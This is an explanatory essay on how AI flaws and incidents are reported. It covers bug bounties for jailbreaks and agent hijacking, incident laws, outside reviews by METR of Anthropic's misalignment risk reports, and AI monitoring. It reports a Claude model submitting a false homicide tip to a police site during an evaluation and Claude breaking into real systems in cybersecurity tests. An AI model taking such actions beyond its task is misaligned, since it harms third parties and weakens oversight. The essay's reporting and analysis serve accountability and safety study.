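| What a report contains | The affected version, steps to reproduce the fault and the likely damage | No agreed format |
| Who receives it | The maker's security team, or a neutral coordinator | A safety team, a security team or general support |
| Deadline | By custom, often 90 days before publication | None agreed |
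| Legal protection | Many makers promise not to sue, and US prosecutors have a policy against charging good-faith researchers | Often limited to security research |
| Public record | A numbered entry in a shared catalogue | Several databases, built largely from news reports |

The gap in legal protection matters because testing a model for dangerous behaviour can break the developer's terms of use. Midjourney repeatedly banned the film artist Reid Southen while he was documenting that its image generator reproduced scenes from copyrighted films. A company can have good reasons to ban people who try to misuse its product, but it may have trouble telling them apart from careful testers.

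AI flaws are also harder to demonstrate than software bugs. A bug often appears every time someone repeats the same steps, whereas a language model may answer the same question differently each time. Suppose it gives a harmful answer 1% of the time. An engineer who tries the request 20 times has an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) of seeing nothing wrong, and may close the report. In a million such conversations, the harmful answer would appear about 10,000 times.

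*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system for reporting flaws in AI models. People who find a flaw would fill in a standard form with the model's version, the policy it broke, how often the flaw occurs and who it affects. If the flaw appears only some of the time, they would include enough examples and statistics for someone else to check the rate. Developers would accept reports on a wide range of flaws and promise not to punish people who followed the rules. A shared coordination centre would pass each report to other companies whose models might have the same flaw. Models often share flaws because developers use similar data and methods.

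The proposal would help the people harmed as well as professional testers, since its form has room to describe real events and the harm they caused. But open reporting also attracts many useless reports. The volunteers who maintain curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended their bug bounty in January 2026 after a flood of worthless reports written with AI. A developer with hundreds of millions of users would need many more staff to read every report, and some of the most serious ones would still have to wait. No coordination centre appears to have become the recognised place to report AI flaws.

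### What the bounties pay for

A bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting faults. OpenAI (2026) opened one for safety problems in March, alongside its older bounty for security holes. Anthropic and Google had announced their own schemes in 2025.

| | OpenAI, March 2026 | Anthropic, May 2025 | Google, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main targets | Hijacked AI agents, harmful actions by agents, leaks of company secrets and ways round account bans | Methods that defeat Claude's safeguards on weapons across many questions | Attacks that make AI products take harmful actions or leak data |
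| Main exclusion | Jailbreaks | Most other harms | Jailbreaks and other problems with what a model writes |
| Who could take part | Researchers who applied | Invited researchers | The public |
| Top payment | $7,500 | $25,000 | $20,000, before bonuses |

OpenAI handles jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its safeguards, through private campaigns on particular harms, such as biological weapons, and invites researchers to apply. It pays up to $7,500 for reports of severe, consistently reproducible problems that include clear steps for fixing them, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. For example, an attack that uses text to hijack someone else's agent must work at least half the time to qualify.

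These conditions suit a security professional. A mother whose son has spent months talking to a chatbot can't reproduce those conversations, and she is unlikely to know what engineers should change. OpenAI may also reward other flaws case by case, but it refers to "direct paths to user harm" and asks for "discrete remediation steps". Suppose ChatGPT kept inventing criminal records for people with a certain surname. Many of those people might not use ChatGPT, and no discrete step would remove the association from the model. The category for harmful actions by agents is broader, because OpenAI requires only "plausible and material harm" and doesn't specify who must be harmed.

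OpenAI has a fair reason to leave bias out of its bounty. A company can fairly pay for a flaw only if it can confirm that the flaw exists, and confirming bias may take hundreds of comparisons. But OpenAI should still have an equivalent channel where someone must read and answer reports of bias, which the thumbs-down button doesn't provide.

Outsiders can learn little about what happens to reports. OpenAI's security bounty paid rewards for 409 vulnerabilities between April 2023 and March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine. That figure doesn't show how many reports OpenAI rejected or how long repairs took. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a total for its safety bounty.

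*To Err Is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a more open trial at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2024, where 495 hackers tested OLMo, a language model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. Members of OLMo's safety team judged the reports and paid for those that showed a need to change the model's public documentation. The reports led to changes in the description of OLMo's purpose and limits, not in the model. These changes are much more useful to a company choosing a model than to someone the model has already harmed.

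### Who must report an incident?

Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, a public collection that started in 2020. Volunteers and staff can record a harm even if the developer denies it, but they can't make the developer reply. Since the database relies heavily on published news, a harm that no journalist covers is less likely to get in. Its entries help researchers look for patterns, but it would be hard to show that an entry alone had made a company change a product.

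SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to accept reports of a "critical safety incident" from members of the public, who don't have to be customers. Developers of the most powerful models must report these incidents to the office within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

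But the definition excludes most complaints people have about AI. It covers death or injury after someone steals a model or its developer loses control of it, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. It also covers some cases where a model deceives its developer to escape controls. A biased hiring program wouldn't qualify, and neither would most of the pictures Grok made of women in bikinis.

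The EU defines a serious incident more broadly, including serious harm to one person's health and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so discrimination can count. Makers of high-risk systems will have to report such incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days, but this duty has little practical effect for now because the EU has postponed the high-risk rules. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. Those that signed the safety chapter of the EU's code accepted deadlines ranging from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for harms such as damage to property.

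Neither California nor the EU yet gives the public a useful record of reports. California exempts the reports from its public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to publish its first anonymised summary until 2027. The EU doesn't require the AI Office to publish individual reports. Confidentiality may encourage companies to be frank and keeps details from attackers, but it means a person who files a report may never learn whether others had the same problem.

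### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026 Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. Claude filled in the site's tip form, indicating it might have information about one of the cases, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

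Nobody at the police department noticed the tip. The tip site's records marked it as spam, and it never reached investigators. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October, which was 81 days after the tip. Two days later, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026), which described this kind of behaviour without naming the organisations involved. The police department identified itself in a public statement.

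The police called a two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (The Business Times, October 2026). It isn't clear how much of that time passed before anyone at Anthropic noticed, and Fortune gives no date for the discovery. That date would help show whether the delay calls for better monitoring to speed up detection or a deadline for notification.

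Incident-reporting laws would probably not have helped. A spam filter caught the tip and nobody was killed or injured, so the incident falls well outside California's definition, and it does not appear to meet any part of the EU's. Anthropic notified the police and the other agencies anyway, and briefed the White House. It also said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely, and it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension is the more convincing fix, because a model without live access can't submit a form to a real website, however it behaves.

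Anthropic says the cases it found had minimal real-world impact, which seems fair for the Philadelphia case. But that was partly luck, because if the tip had got through, a detective might have spent days on it, or a victim's family might have heard that there was news. The detective would have had no reason to suspect an AI model or to send Anthropic a flaw report. Forms submitted by AI agents could carry a label and a contact address, which would at least let website operators complain to the right company.

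The episode shows how much the public record depends on developers reporting on themselves. In September, according to Fortune, OpenAI disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by its own models. A company that publishes its incidents looks worse than one that keeps quiet, so voluntary disclosure deserves some credit but can't be relied on.

### Reviewers inside the company

METR, an outside non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company assesses the dangers of its own models. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers didn't intend.

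Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October, gave METR's best guess that the section's conclusion was right. They based that mainly on the limits of the models' abilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, a judgement that readers of that version could not have reached.

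The three reviewers had read Anthropic's internal report but had not inspected the systems it described. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic, 2026). The team has six members, with company hardware and desks, according to a Japanese news article, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). On 5 November, METR published two documents, based on deeper access, about whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research and how dangerous that was.

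| | Review of 20 October | Documents of 5 November |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The internal risk report | The internal report and extensive other private data |
| Anthropic's rights | To veto publication or redact any part | To redact non-public information |
| Redactions | None | Most of the evidence METR found most informative about the speed-up |
| Conclusion on risk | Probably low, but poorly supported | Low, but an early warning threshold may have been crossed |

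METR learned more in November, but because of redactions, its readers could check less of it. METR could still publish its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) and say when they depended on hidden evidence. Anthropic said the redactions removed information that could help other developers move faster, which is a serious concern in a report on the speed of AI research. METR openly disagreed with the company on one point, writing in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026) that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

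No public evidence links a specific change at Anthropic to the October review. Anthropic announced the wider access five days before the review was published, so that can't have been a response to its publication. The evidence is clearer for other reviews. In May, METR (2026) judged the evidence in part of Anthropic's February report inadequate, and then updated its review to cover revisions it expected Anthropic to make. Those revisions would improve the report, but not necessarily the models.

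Preparing records for METR also led Anthropic to find an incident that its own checks had missed. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests for cases where Claude broke into real systems, and found three. In August, while gathering the records for METR, Anthropic's staff came across a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, as it explains in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026). It found nothing else as serious.

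OpenAI provides the best example of a repair. Two researchers, from METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing how the company monitors its internal agents, according to METR. When they began, OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, which train models using reward signals. OpenAI said in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) that it now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. The test very probably contributed to this change, since it addresses the same lack of monitoring, although OpenAI may already have been planning it.

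### Can a guest be an inspector?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) rejects the comparison because a bank can't ask its supervisor to leave. It also argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to the industry. METR discloses that it works from a research centre that also hosts some people from AI companies. It also discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at such companies, which might require an accountant to withdraw from an audit.

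His strongest point is about authority, since METR can publish an unwelcome opinion but can't order Anthropic to fix anything. The worry about independence is also reasonable, although METR's blunt October review is some evidence against it. Staffing may improve, since METR secured about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August.

Cotra (2026) thinks outside evaluators are valuable, but writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Greater independence wouldn't solve this problem. A laboratory that tests oximeters can compare each reading with a blood sample, but METR has no equivalent reference standard, so it has to rely on judgement. When the company redacts the evidence, other experts can't easily argue with that judgement.

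An invited reviewer also looks for the dangers that the invitation covers. The October and November reviews concerned misaligned models and the pace of AI research, so nothing in their scope would lead METR to check whether Claude gives worse medical advice in Telugu. It would be unfair to blame METR for not finding out.

### Who can't file?

No developer appears to have published the share of flaw reports it answers or fixes, or a breakdown of reporters by country, language or occupation. The closest figure to a response rate comes from the 2023 survey of ChatGPT users, in which 11% of commenters had heard back from OpenAI. These commenters had sent ordinary feedback, so researchers who file detailed reports may hear back more often.

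People with no developer to write to are worse off still. An applicant rejected by hiring software may know the employer but not which company supplied the model. If someone downloads and alters an open model, the original developer can improve the next version but can't repair the altered copy, and the person running it may be anonymous. Some people, like the Philadelphia police until October, don't know that an AI system was involved at all.
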